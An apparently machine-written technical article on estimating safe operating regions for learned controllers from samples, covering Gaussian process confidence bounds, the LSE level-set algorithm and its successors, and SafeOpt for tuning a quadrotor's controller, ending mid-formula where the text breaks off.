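# Estimating safe regions for learned controllers from samples, and using them as constraints during learning

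## What a safe region is and what samples can say about it

Safe-region estimation, a problem in control engineering and machine learning, uses a finite number of measurements to find the conditions under which a machine, such as a robot, car or drone, can run without failing. A controller is a rule that maps the machine's current situation to an action, and a learned controller is one whose parameters come from data. A learned controller usually works in some situations and fails in others, and nobody knows the boundary between them in advance. Level-set estimation is a family of statistical methods for locating this boundary. These methods model an unknown safety function and label each point by whether the function is above or below a threshold. Engineers can then use the estimated region as a constraint, letting the learned controller act freely inside it and switching to a more trusted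 controller at the edge.

The *state* of a system is the list of numbers that, together with future actions and disturbances, determines its future motion. For a car on a straight road, these are position and speed. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) writes the motion as x(k+1) = f(x(k), u(k), w(k)), where x(k) is the state at time step k, u(k) is the action and w(k) is a disturbance such as a gust of wind. A controller, or policy, is a function π that gives the action u(k) = π(x(k)). *Failure states* are those the system must never enter.

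### A car in front of a wall

Suppose a car is driving straight at a wall with speed v and distance d left. It cannot steer, and hitting the wall is the only failure. If its maximum deceleration is a, the car needs v/a seconds and v²/(2a) metres to stop. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to a formal safety rule for automated driving, includes the same expression for distance. A realistic maximum for a is 8 m/s², which is the emergency braking limit in *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to obstacles in their path. With that deceleration, a car travelling at 20 m/s needs 25 m to stop.

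A car 10 m from the wall at that speed has not crashed, so it obeys the constraint, and it will keep obeying it for a little over half a second. Then it will hit the wall at about 15 m/s, even under full braking. Such states occur in practice. At a look-ahead time of half a second, no constant braking within the limit could have prevented the collision in 22% of samples in one *ReactBench-AD* dataset and 28% in the other.

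*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) gives the general definition of a safe region as the viability kernel, the set of states from which at least one controller avoids failure for all time. From any state outside it, every trajectory fails within finite time. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves a counterpart for stochastic systems. Outside the largest set in which control can keep the system, no fixed policy satisfies the constraint forever with probability 1.

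A particular controller may do worse than the best possible one. A car that only ever brakes at 4 m/s² needs 50 m from 20 m/s. So a *safe set* always belongs to a stated controller: it contains the states from which the system, under that controller, never enters a failure state. For full braking, one function describes it:

g(d, v) = d − v²/(2a).

The value of g is the gap left when the car stops. If a car that stops exactly at the wall counts as unharmed, the safe set is all states with g ≥ 0, called the superlevel set of g at zero. Its boundary, where g = 0, is the level set. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) makes the same division for robots in general. Its constraint set contains the states that are not failures. Its safe set is the largest part of the constraint set in which some controller can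 keep the system under any disturbance within the assumed bounds.

Under full braking, d and v²/(2a) both shrink at the rate v, so g stays constant. A car that begins to brake at g = 3 stops 3 m short of the wall. The set g ≥ 0 is therefore *forward invariant* under full braking, which means that a system that starts in the set never leaves it. The set of states in which the car has not yet crashed is not forward invariant. For more complex systems, engineers establish invariance with Lyapunov functions (energy-like quantities that do not increase along the motion) or compute the set by reachability analysis.

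Anything gentler than full braking reduces g. Coasting at 20 m/s reduces it by 20 m every second. A learned controller may coast or even accelerate while g is positive, provided that full braking takes over before g falls below zero. Full braking is the *backup policy* here, a controller trusted to keep the system in the safe set or return it there, and the component that switches to it is a *safety filter*. Fisac and colleagues use this arrangement, applying the learned policy in the interior of the safe set and the safe policy at its boundary. Braking is a common backup because, as *Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (2026) notes, slowing down brings many robotic systems into a set already known to be safe and invariant. At ten checks a second, the car travels 2 m between checks, so a digital filter must test the state that the proposed action would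 lead to, one step ahead.

### What a finite sample leaves open

The formula for g exists because the example is simple. Some more complicated cases also have one. *Data-Driven Reachable Set Computation using Adaptive Gaussian Process Classification and Monte Carlo* (2019) derives an exact safe set for one car following another with air drag b, where the stopping distance becomes (1/(2b)) ln(1 + bv²/a). With worn tyres, a wet road and a neural network controlling the brakes, there is no formula, but an engineer can still measure g. She drives at a foam wall, starts the braking at a chosen distance and speed, and records the gap that remains. If the car runs through the foam, the overshoot counts as a negative gap. Each run gives a noisy value y = g(x) + ε at one state x.

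Without a further assumption, twenty runs give no information about the value at an untried state. Two functions can match all twenty observed values, yet one equals +10 at the new state and the other equals −10. A thousand more runs at other states would still not determine the value there.

Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) describe the statistical form of this obstacle in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*. If a method's intervals must contain the outcome with a fixed probability at almost every individual point, whatever distribution the data come from, then their expected length is infinite at almost every point that has no probability mass of its own. This is because, without smoothness, nobody can rule out a jump exactly at that point. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) still starts from this limit. In control, *Learning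 Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration* (2025) similarly concedes that estimating the model's error is impossible in general, but becomes possible once the unknown function belongs to a suitable class with a known bound on its complexity.

The simplest such assumption is a known *Lipschitz constant* L, the greatest rate at which g can change with distance between states: |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L·dist(x, x′). If the measurement error never exceeds E, one reading y at x guarantees that g(x′) is at least y − E − L·dist(x, x′). If the car's speed is fixed at 20 m/s, only the distance to the wall varies, and the true L is 1. Suppose a test from 40 m reads 14.5 m, with an error of at most 1 m. With the true L, this test certifies every starting distance from 26.5 m to 53.5 m; the true limit is 25 m. With a cautious L of 2, it certifies only 33.25 m to 46.75 m. With an L of 0.5, which is too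 small, it wrongly certifies distances down to 13 m, including those below 25 m, from which the car will crash.

Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, favour this assumption because practitioners can interpret it as a limit on how sensitive the system is. They also point out that learning L from data is circular, because the measurements must be safe and the engineer needs L to know which ones are.

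The other common assumption limits a function's *RKHS norm*. A kernel k(x, x′) is a function, chosen in advance, that expresses how closely the values at x and x′ are related. Weighted sums of kernels centred on points xᵢ, and the limits of such sums, form the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. The norm of a sum with weights αᵢ is the square root of Σᵢⱼ αᵢαⱼk(xⱼ, xᵢ), and it measures how complex the function is relative to the kernel. If k(x, x) = 1 for every state and k(x, x′) = 0.9 for two neighbouring states, a function equal to 1 at both can have a norm as low as 1.03, while a function equal to 1 at one and −1 at the other has a norm of at least 4.47. An engineer who knows that the norm of g is at most 2 can therefore rule out that g changes from 1 to −1 between these states.

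Knowing that bound is the hard part. In *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026) explain that finite data generally give only an underestimate. The function of least norm that passes through the measurements never has a larger norm than the true function, and a narrow spike between two measured states does not show up in the data. Their method computes this least norm on increasingly dense grids and extrapolates from the rate at which it levels off. It requires that the function can be sampled safely and without noise, that the function is somewhat smoother than membership of the RKHS requires, and that the kernel has finite smoothness, which excludes the widely used Gaussian kernel. The foam-wall tests would not meet these conditions, because every reading is noisy. Newer error bounds, such as those in *Scalable Gaussian Process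 Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026), still require an upper bound on the norm.

### Gaussian process regression

Most level-set methods need an estimate of g at every state together with a measure of doubt. *Gaussian process (GP) regression* supplies both. It treats the values of g at any finite collection of states as jointly normal, with covariances that the kernel specifies. Write y for the list of measured values, K for the matrix of kernel values between measured states, k(x) for the list of kernel values between x and those states, λ for the variance of the noise and I for the identity matrix. With a prior mean of zero, the posterior mean and variance at x are

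μ(x) = k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

σ(x)² = k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹k(x).

The mean is a weighted sum of the measured values. The standard deviation σ(x) starts at its prior value and shrinks near measured states. For a fixed kernel, it depends on where the measurements were taken but not on their values.

Suppose the engineer starts with a prior standard deviation of 10 m and noise of 1 m, and has only the reading of 14.5 m. For a state whose prior correlation with the tested state is 0.9, the formulas give a mean of 12.9 m and a standard deviation of 4.4 m. With a confidence multiplier β of 2, the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) runs from about 4 m to 22 m. This is all above zero, so she labels the state safe. At a correlation of 0.5, the interval runs from about −10 m to 25 m, so she leaves the state undecided.

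The predictions depend heavily on the kernel, and a bad kernel gives misleading predictions without warning. Schoellig and colleagues illustrate this with a car on wavy terrain, where one stretch of road has no measurements. A model with exactly the right periodic structure predicted the missing stretch well. A GP with tuned settings gave wide intervals there, as it should. Models with the wrong structure or kernel settings made biased, overconfident predictions.

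How large should β be? If g were a random draw from the GP prior, a β of 2 would cover its value at any one state about 95% of the time. But the car and the road are fixed, and only the noise is random. For a fixed g, Fiedler and colleagues cite as the most common choice in analyses of safe optimisation a bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan (2017):

β = B + R√(2(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))).

B is an upper bound on the function's RKHS norm, R is the scale of the noise, and δ is the accepted probability of error. The maximum information gain, γ, is an upper limit on how much the measurements so far could have revealed about the function. Even with R = 0, the multiplier equals B, so a norm bound of 10 gives an interval of ten standard deviations on each side. *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the noise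 has a hard limit, engineers can also obtain a bound that holds with certainty and keeps the structure of a GP interval.

### Two errors and three guarantees

Labeling an unsafe state safe is a *false-safe* error, and the car may hit the wall as a result. The opposite error, *false-unsafe*, makes the car brake earlier than necessary. Because hitting the wall is much worse than braking early, a cautious engineer treats undecided states as unsafe and aims for an *inner approximation*, an estimated safe set that lies wholly inside the true one.

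Azzimonti, Ginsbourger and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive Design of Experiments for Conservative Estimation of Excursion Sets*, measure how much of the true set this caution leaves out. Their practical case is a nuclear storage facility, where mistakenly labelling a configuration safe could permit a chain reaction. In a smaller example, on an interval of length 1 with ten measurements, an estimate that gave both kinds of error equal weight wrongly included a length of 0.084 and wrongly left out 0.025. A conservative estimate wrongly included nothing but left out 0.121. The empty set is also an inner approximation, so avoiding false-safe errors is of little value unless the estimated set is large enough to use.

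Guarantees against false-safe errors come in three kinds, and authors do not always make clear which one they offer. A *pointwise* guarantee means that, for any one state labelled safe, the probability that the label is right is at least, say, 95%. A *uniform* guarantee covers all states at once, so that with probability 95% the estimated set contains no unsafe state. If a hundred labels are independent and each is 95% reliable, the chance that all are right is below 1%. Neighbouring states are far from independent, so the drop is usually smaller. In one example from Azzimonti and colleagues, the set of all points with at least a 95% chance of belonging to the true set lay wholly inside it with probability 0.87. To reach 0.95 for the whole set, they had to require 98.7% at each point. An exploring controller needs a uniform guarantee because it visits many states and a single failure can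 end the experiment. The β formula above provides one over all states and all times, if the norm bound is correct.

An *average* guarantee applies to states drawn at random. In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) sample states from an estimated safe set, simulate the controller from each, and use the number of failures to bound the unsafe fraction of the set with high confidence. This requires no Lipschitz constant or RKHS norm, which makes it attractive for neural networks, but it does not show where the unsafe states are. Barber and colleagues give a medical example in which a prediction that is right for 95% of patients may be wrong for every patient under 25. In the car's case, the unsafe states might form a thin strip along the boundary, where a controller that has learned to brake late spends its time.

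Barber and colleagues also show that, without assumptions on the distribution, a method that must be right 95% of the time within every group making up at least a tenth of the population can do essentially no better than one that is right 99.5% of the time overall.

### During training and afterwards

An estimated safe set can limit a controller's actions during or after training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) passes every training action through a filter, which prevents violations during training as long as each episode begins in a safe state. The learner may then depend on the filter and perform badly without it. This dependence does no harm if the filter stays in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) deliberately uses the same filter and fallback policy during and after training, so that the policy learns strategies that seldom trigger an override. *Provably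 Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* gives conditions under which the final filtered policy performs within a small margin of the best safe policy.

During training, the estimate of the safe region grows with the data, but the data may come only from states already labelled safe. Learning therefore has to start from an *initial safe set*, a few states known to be safe beforehand, and a false-unsafe error can persist because it blocks the measurement that would correct it. For use after training, the engineer can fix the estimate in advance and build it from simulated runs that include crashes. Each training update also changes the learned controller, so earlier measurements of how it brakes go out of date, whereas the safe set of a fixed backup policy stays the same as long as the car and the road do.

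## The LSE algorithm, tested on a lake and a computer network

A Gaussian process can label states from any set of measurements, but an engineer must choose where to measure. Measurements far from the boundary are mostly wasted because the labels there are already clear. *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation* (Gotovos, Casati and colleagues, 2013) introduced LSE, an algorithm that uses the same confidence intervals both to label points and to choose the next measurement. One application was mapping algae in a lake, where the user wants to know which parts of the water exceed a chlorophyll limit and the boat taking measurements has limited time and battery power.

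### How LSE labels points and chooses measurements

LSE takes a finite list of points, a GP prior for the unknown function g, a threshold h and a tolerance ε. At the start, every point is unclassified and could have any value. The algorithm repeats four steps until no unclassified points remain:

1. For each unclassified point x, it computes the interval μ(x) ± βσ(x) and keeps only the part that overlaps with all of the point's earlier intervals. If the old interval was 0.5 to 1.3 and the new one is 0.6 to 1.4, the remaining region is 0.6 to 1.3. (Gotovos and colleagues write the multiplier as √β; here β is the multiplier itself.)
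2. It moves x to the set "above" if the lower end of the region plus ε is greater than h, and to the set "below" if the upper end minus ε is at most h. These labels are permanent.
3. Among the points still unclassified, it measures the one with the greatest *ambiguity*. This is the smaller of two distances: from h up to the upper end of the region, and from h down to the lower end.
4. It updates the GP with the new reading.

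Suppose that h = 1.0, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, and that the first round gives these values for three points:

| Point | Mean | Standard deviation | Region | Label | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.40 | 0.10 | 1.20 to 1.60 | above | none |
| B | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 to 1.30 | unclassified | 0.30 |
| C | 1.05 | 0.30 | 0.45 to 1.65 | unclassified | 0.55 |

All of A's region is above the threshold, so its label is clear. The regions of B and C extend more than 0.1 past the threshold on both sides. B's region reaches 0.3 above it and 0.5 below, so its ambiguity is 0.3. C's region reaches 0.65 above and 0.55 below, so its ambiguity is 0.55 and LSE measures C next. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the reading is 1.25, C's mean moves to 1.23 and its standard deviation falls to about 0.095. Its region is then 1.04 to 1.42, so LSE labels it "above".

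### The straddle rule

When the latest interval lies inside all the earlier ones, the ambiguity of a point equals βσ(x) − |μ(x) − h|. For C, this is 2 × 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.55. With β = 1.96, the formula is the *straddle* rule, which *Active Learning For Identifying Function Threshold Boundaries* (Bryan, Schneider and colleagues, 2005) proposed as a heuristic, without a proof that it converges.

The rule needs both of its terms. If the algorithm has measured a point many times, the estimate there might have a mean of exactly 1.0, the threshold, and a standard deviation of 0.01. The chance that the point lies above the threshold is still 50%, so a rule that always measures where the label is least certain would keep choosing it over B, which has a 31% chance of being above. The straddle rule would choose B, because B's score is 0.29 and the well-measured point's is about 0.02. A rule that uses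 only the standard deviation would spread measurements over the whole domain, including parts far from the boundary.

Bryan and colleagues compared these rules on a wavy two-dimensional function, counting the measurements each needed to classify 99% of test points correctly. Straddle needed 106 on average, the maximum-variance rule 207 and random choice 617. The rule based only on uncertainty about the label had not reached 99% after 10,000. On a discontinuous function, however, straddle needed 963 measurements, while a rule that multiplied the probability of misclassification by the standard deviation needed 740. The group then used its method to find which values of seven cosmological parameters fit the cosmic microwave background, where each simulation took about three minutes.

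### What ε-accurate means

A wrong label matters more when the true value is far from the threshold. Gotovos and colleagues therefore define a *misclassification loss* for each point. It is zero if the label is right, h − g(x) if LSE has wrongly labelled the point "above", and g(x) − h if it has wrongly labelled it "below". A result is *ε-accurate* if no point has a loss greater than ε. Each label is then correct for some threshold between h − ε and h + ε.

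Theorem 1 of the 2013 paper assumes that g is a random draw from a known GP and that the noise is Gaussian. For a list of |D| points, it sets the multiplier in round t to

β = √(2 ln(|D|π²t²/(6δ))).

LSE then stops after a finite number of rounds, and its result is ε-accurate with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee is uniform, and the formula comes from adding up the chances of error. A normal variable lies more than β standard deviations from its mean with probability at most exp(−β²/2), which here equals 6δ/(|D|π²t²). These probabilities sum to δ over all points and rounds, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6. LSE needs intervals that hold in every round, because a single interval that misses the true value would permanently exclude that value from the intersected region.

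The proof also limits the number of measurements. The regions only shrink, and LSE always measures the most ambiguous point, so the ambiguity of the measured point never rises from one round to the next. It is also at most βσ(x), and a measurement where σ(x) is large yields a lot of information. The total information cannot exceed the maximum information gain γ. If the prior variance is at most 1 and the noise variance is λ, it follows that the greatest ambiguity after T rounds is at most β√(2γ/(T ln(1 + 1/λ))). Once this falls to ε, every point gets a label. LSE therefore stops by the time that

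T ≥ 2β²γ/(ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)).

Halving ε roughly quadruples this bound. The bound depends on the dimension d of the domain through γ, which for the Gaussian kernel grows like (ln T)^(d+1). Gotovos and colleagues obtain the condition T/(ln T)^(d+2) ≥ C/ε², where C depends on the domain, the kernel settings and δ. Each extra dimension brings another factor of ln T, which is about 7 at a thousand measurements. The amount of computation grows much faster with dimension. A grid with 100 values per axis has 10,000 points in two dimensions and a trillion in six, and LSE updates the interval of every unclassified point in every round.

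In *Dose-finding design based on level set estimation*, Seno, Matsui and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem for a fixed function with a known bound on its RKHS norm. Their multiplier is much like Chowdhury and Gopalan's.

### The servers and the lake

Gotovos and colleagues tested LSE on two sets of real measurements. One contained the round-trip times of a signal sent to 1,768 servers around the world. Each point was a server's longitude and latitude, and the task was to find the region where the time exceeded 200 milliseconds. They used 200 of the readings to fit the kernel and the other 1,568 for the test.

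The other set contained 2,024 chlorophyll measurements that an autonomous boat had taken in a vertical cross-section of Lake Zurich. The researchers fitted a GP to them, took values from it on a grid of 100 × 100 points, and set the threshold at 1.3 fluorescence units. LSE itself uses a GP, so learning values generated by one gave it an advantage that it did not have in the server test.

The score was F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of points labelled "above" that are above) and recall (the share of points truly above that the algorithm finds). LSE and straddle did about equally well on both datasets, as expected from their nearly identical selection rules, and both algorithms clearly outperformed the maximum-variance rule. Bogunovic, Scarlett and colleagues (2016), in *Truncated Variance Reduction*, found the same ordering when they repeated the lake test 100 times with a coarser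 grid and a threshold of 1.5.

In these experiments, LSE used a constant β of 3 because Gotovos and colleagues considered the theorem's values too conservative. With 10,000 points and δ = 0.05, the theorem's formula gives about 5.0 in the first round and 6.6 in the hundredth. The theorem therefore does not cover the version of LSE that achieved the good F1 scores. Later comparisons have often kept the value of 3 by habit.

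A boat also has to travel between measurements, and the most ambiguous point may be at the other end of the lake. Gotovos and colleagues reduced the distance by choosing 30 points at a time and planning a short route through them. Since the GP's standard deviation does not depend on the readings, the algorithm can update it after each choice, before any readings arrive. This prevents it from choosing 30 neighbouring points, as it would if it took the 30 with the highest scores. Because the means are out of date until the batch is complete, the researchers raised β to 4. Without batches, the boat would have had to travel more than six times as far to reach an F1 of 0.95. *A finite-horizon approach to active level set estimation* (Kearns, Jedynak and Lipor, 2024) presents a method that plans several measurements ahead and accounts for travel. On air-quality data, it had about one fifth of the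 error of competing algorithms at less than half the cost.

### Why LSE is not yet a safety method

LSE's way of choosing measurements is dangerous if g is a safety function and each measurement runs the real machine. In the example, LSE next measured point C, which had about a 43% chance of being below the threshold. LSE tends to pick such points because, among points with the same standard deviation, ambiguity is greatest where the chance of failure is one half. A reading on the wrong side of the limit does no harm in a lake, but it could mean that a car hits a wall.

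LSE therefore suits a simulator better than a real machine. On a real machine, it would have to measure only at points already known to be safe, as its successor SafeOpt does.

Seno and colleagues faced a milder form of this problem in cancer trials. They look for the highest dose at which the probability of severe side effects stays below a target such as 30%, so the acceptable doses are those *below* the threshold. Suppose one dose has a 60% chance of being acceptable and the next higher dose has a 40% chance. A rule based only on the probability of misclassification gives both a score of 0.4. Seno and colleagues multiply this score by the rth power of the chance that the dose is acceptable. With r = 1, the scores become 0.24 and 0.16, so the lower dose ranks first. They also don't skip dose levels on the way up, and they exclude doses that are too likely to be toxic. In simulations, their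 design gave fewer overdoses than existing designs and estimated the right dose more accurately. Reducing overdoses without eliminating them is acceptable in a trial where some patients are expected to have side effects, but it would not protect a robot that a single failure can destroy.

LSE's error is also symmetric. A state with a mean of 1.10 and a standard deviation of 0.08, again with β = 2, has a region of 0.94 to 1.26. Since 0.94 + 0.1 is greater than 1.0, LSE labels the state "above", although its true value may be 0.94. An ε-accurate result can therefore contain false-safe errors. For the car in front of the wall, with ε = 1 m, LSE could label a state safe even though the car would need another metre to stop.

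The F1 score has the same symmetry. If every state labelled safe is safe (100% precision) and recall is 90.5%, the F1 score is 0.95. Swapping the two values gives the same score, even though almost one in ten of the states labelled safe is then unsafe.

Raising the threshold by ε makes the error one-sided. If the engineer runs LSE with a threshold of h + ε, it labels a state "above" only when the lower end of the state's region is greater than h. The state with the region 0.94 to 1.26 now stays unclassified until further measurements narrow the region. As long as the intervals contain the true function, every state labelled "above" has a value greater than h, so the estimated set is an inner approximation. However, LSE may label states with values between h and h + 2ε "below". With ε = 1 m, the estimated set might exclude states from which the car would stop up to 2 m short of the wall. The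 bound on the number of measurements has the same form as before, because Theorem 1 holds for any threshold.

### Later algorithms

Bogunovic and colleagues leave the tolerance out of the labelling rule. Their algorithm, TruVaR, labels a point "above" only if its whole interval is above h, and leaves points close to the threshold unclassified. They call a result ε-accurate if all labels are correct and every unclassified point is within ε/2 of h. An engineer who treats unclassified points as unsafe then gets a one-sided error without shifting the threshold.

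TruVaR also chooses measurements differently. LSE measures the point whose own label is most uncertain, whereas TruVaR picks the measurement that would most reduce the total variance of all unclassified points, relative to the measurement's cost. It counts no improvement beyond a target precision, which it tightens in stages. In a version of the lake test that charged for distance and depth, *Truncated Variance Reduction* reports a higher F1 at a much lower total cost than LSE, which ignored costs. In another test, TruVaR could choose more accurate readings at a higher cost. It began with noisy, low-cost readings, moved gradually to accurate ones, and did better than LSE run at any single noise level.

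A safety engineer may care more about finding a large safe set than about labelling every point. Zanette, Zhang and Kochenderfer (2018) designed a rule for this goal. It chooses the measurement expected to add the most volume to the region that is above the threshold with high probability under the GP, and includes a variance term to keep it exploring.

How far could better algorithms reduce the number of measurements? Mason, Camilleri and colleagues (2021), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Level Set Estimation*, answer this with a lower bound for functions that are linear in known features. Let p be the shares of the measurements that go to each point, and let V(x, p) be the resulting variance of the estimate at x, multiplied by the number of measurements. With a noise variance of 1, any algorithm that returns the exact set with probability at least 1 − δ needs on average at least

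2 ln(1/(2.4δ)) · minₚ maxₓ V(x, p)/(g(x) − h)²

measurements. A point 0.05 from the threshold therefore needs a hundred times as many measurements as an equally well-covered point 0.5 away. The earlier bounds for LSE and TruVaR are looser because they treat every point as if it were as close to the threshold as the closest one. Mason and colleagues also give an algorithm, MELK, that works in phases. Each phase halves the permitted error and calculates the best shares for the points that are still undecided. In the linear case, its number of measurements matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. In a GP test with heavy noise, however, MELK performed much like TruVaR, so the sharper theory brought little practical gain there.

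MELK's default output needs care in safety applications because it includes every point the algorithm has not ruled out, even undecided ones. In one of the paper's examples, a shipping channel must be at least 20 m deep, and the default set could include shallower water. Mason and colleagues note that MELK can instead return only the points it has confirmed. The tolerance then causes only false-unsafe errors. But if the kernel's function space can only approximate g, a margin of error remains on both sides, and more data will not remove it.

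All these guarantees apply to a finite list of points, while a car's distance and speed vary continuously. A coarse grid can miss a narrow unsafe region between its points, and a fine one takes longer to compute. In *Multiscale Gaussian Process Level Set Estimation*, Shekhar and Javidi (2019) address this by tracking uncertainty over regions as well as at points. In *Active Level Set Estimation for Continuous Search Space with Theoretical Guarantee*, Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) use no grid and measure wherever σ(x)/max(ε, |μ(x) − h|) is greatest. In the example, this gives 2 for B and 3 for C, so this rule also selects C. The ε in the denominator stops the algorithm from returning endlessly to a well-measured point on the boundary.

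The main condition in Ngo and colleagues' theorem is the same expression as LSE's bound, 2β²γ/(ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)), but with a fixed β. With β = 2 instead of 5, it requires roughly a sixth as many measurements. Fewer are needed because the guarantee is weaker and applies pointwise. At β = 2, the result for any one point is correct to within 2ε with a probability of about 95%.

Researchers who replace the theoretical β with a convenient constant also lose the guarantee that LSE's result is reliable when it stops. Inatsu, Takeno and colleagues (2024), in *Active Learning for Level Set Estimation Using Randomized Straddle Algorithms*, draw the multiplier at random and bound the expected loss. Ishibashi, Matsui and colleagues (2025), in *An (ε,δ)-accurate level set estimation with a stopping criterion*, use the GP to calculate when to stop. For each point, they take the smallest of three probabilities: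 that g(x) is above h, below h, or outside a band of width ε around h. This number is small if g(x) is clearly above, below or close to h. They measure next where it is largest.

The sum of these numbers over all points is an upper limit on the probability that the result is not ε-accurate in Bogunovic and colleagues' sense. The algorithm stops when the sum is small enough. For 95% confidence with 10,000 points, the sum must fall to 0.05, an average of 0.000005 per point. The same confidence applies to a minimum F1 score. If the algorithm has labelled 900 points "above" and left 100 undecided, F1 is at least 1,800/1,900, or about 0.95.

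Ishibashi and colleagues tested the method on standard functions and on quality data from silicon ingots. It classified points about as well as existing methods and stopped once it had explored enough. But the probabilities in the sum all come from the GP, so if the kernel is wrong and the model is overconfident, the sum falls too soon and the algorithm can stop with unsafe points in the set labelled "above".

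## SafeOpt and the tuning of a quadrotor's controller

In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) used the estimated safe region as a constraint on measurement. Unlike LSE, their algorithm, SafeOpt, tries only points it has already certified as safe, and uses the results to certify more. It also differs from LSE in exploring the safe region to find the point with the highest value.

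When engineers tune a controller with SafeOpt, each point is a complete controller, not a state. A point might be a pair of gains, numbers that set how strongly a drone reacts to its position error and its speed. To measure the point, an engineer flies the drone with these gains from a fixed starting position and computes a score for the whole flight. The point is safe if its score is at or above a threshold. A safe score does not guarantee safety for flights that start elsewhere, and SafeOpt does not intervene during a flight.

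### Three sets of settings

SafeOpt needs a finite list of settings, a GP prior for the score f, a threshold h, a Lipschitz constant L and at least one setting known to be safe. As in LSE, each setting a has a confidence interval that can only shrink from round to round. Let l(a) and u(a) be its lower and upper ends, and d(a, a′) the distance between two settings. In each round, SafeOpt forms three sets:

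- The safe set S contains every setting a′ for which l(a) − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h for some a that was already in S.
- The potential maximizers M are the settings in S for which u(a) is at least as high as the largest l in S. Any of them could still be the best.
- The potential expanders G are the settings in S for which u(a) − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h for some a′ outside S. A good result at one of them could enlarge S.

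It then tries the setting in M or G with the widest interval, u(a) − l(a).

Suppose an engineer is tuning a single gain in steps of 0.05, with h = 0 and L = 2. After a few flights at the initial gain of 0.40, the confidence interval for the score there is 0.6 to 1.0. The score can fall by at most 2 per unit of gain, so the lower bound of 0.6 certifies every gain within 0.6/2 = 0.3 of 0.40 as safe, from 0.10 to 0.70.

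At a gain of 0.70, the GP's interval for the score might still be −0.4 to 1.6. This gain is a potential maximizer, because 1.6 is higher than the best lower bound of 0.6. It is also a potential expander, because a true score of 1.6 would certify gains up to 1.50. SafeOpt tries either 0.70 or 0.10 next, since both have intervals 2.0 wide, compared with 0.4 at the initial gain. The GP alone does not rule out a failure at 0.70, but the Lipschitz constant does, by guaranteeing a score of at least 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

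If the flight narrows the interval to between 0.5 and 0.9, S grows to include gains up to 0.95. If the interval narrows to between 0.02 and 0.08, even the upper end is too low to certify the next gain, 0.05 away. SafeOpt then removes 0.70 from both M and G and tests another gain.

The expanders matter because SafeOpt may have to try mediocre controllers before it can reach a better one. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tries the certified setting with the highest upper bound. On 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, the simpler rule did worse on average. It sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because it ignored points just above the threshold whose measurement would have let it reach a better region. They also tested SafeOpt on film ratings and on recordings of muscle activity in rats with spinal cord injuries, where the settings were positions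 of stimulating electrodes. In these tests, SafeOpt very rarely chose anything below the threshold, while a standard optimiser without the safety constraint soon did.

### What the theorem promises

No safe algorithm can be sure of finding the best setting overall, so the theorem compares SafeOpt with a more modest target. Imagine knowing f to within ε at every setting in S. That knowledge would certify the larger set

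R(S) = S together with every a′ for which f(a) − ε − L·d(a, a′) ≥ h for some a in S.

The *reachable set* is the result of applying R repeatedly to the initial safe set until nothing new appears. The *reachable optimum* is the highest score in that set.

Sui and colleagues assume that f has a known Lipschitz constant and a known bound on its RKHS norm, that the noise is bounded and that the initial settings really are safe. Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting that SafeOpt ever tries is safe, and after enough rounds the setting with the highest lower bound is within ε of the reachable optimum. The safety guarantee is uniform, since it covers the whole sequence of trials. If N is the number of settings that would be reachable with perfect knowledge (ε = 0) and λ is the noise variance, the number of trials T is sufficient once

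T ≥ 8β²γ(N + 1)/(ε² ln(1 + 1/λ)).

For the same β and γ, this is 4(N + 1) times the bound for LSE. The factor N + 1 covers the worst case, in which S grows by one setting at a time and SafeOpt has to reduce its uncertainty again after each step. For 1,000 reachable settings, the bound is about 4,000 times LSE's, far more measurements than anyone would make on a real machine.

The multiplier in the 2015 theorem is just as impractical. It is √(2B + 300γ ln³(t/δ)), where B bounds the square of the RKHS norm. With B = 1, γ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the multiplier is about 470 standard deviations in the tenth round. A later version of the theorem uses a variant of Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier, B + 4R√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ)), where B bounds the norm itself. With a noise scale R of 0.1 and the other values unchanged, this multiplier is about 2.2 standard deviations.

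The reachable optimum can be much worse than the true one. If gains from 0.2 to 0.9 and from 1.2 to 1.5 are safe and those between are not, a search that starts at 0.4 will never reach the second region, however good its controllers are. SafeOpt can also get stuck when there is no unsafe gap. With steps of 0.05 and L = 2, it can move on from a setting only if that setting's score is at least 0.1 + ε above the threshold, so it could not cross a stretch of safe settings that score only 0.05 above the threshold. A finer grid would help it cross such a stretch, and so would a smaller Lipschitz constant if the engineer could justify one.

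### Thirty flights with a quadrotor

SafeOpt's first use on a real robot came from Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*. They tuned the controller that moves a small commercial drone, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, along one horizontal axis. Separate controllers kept the other directions and the heading steady. The control law was

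u = k₁(x − r) + k₂v,

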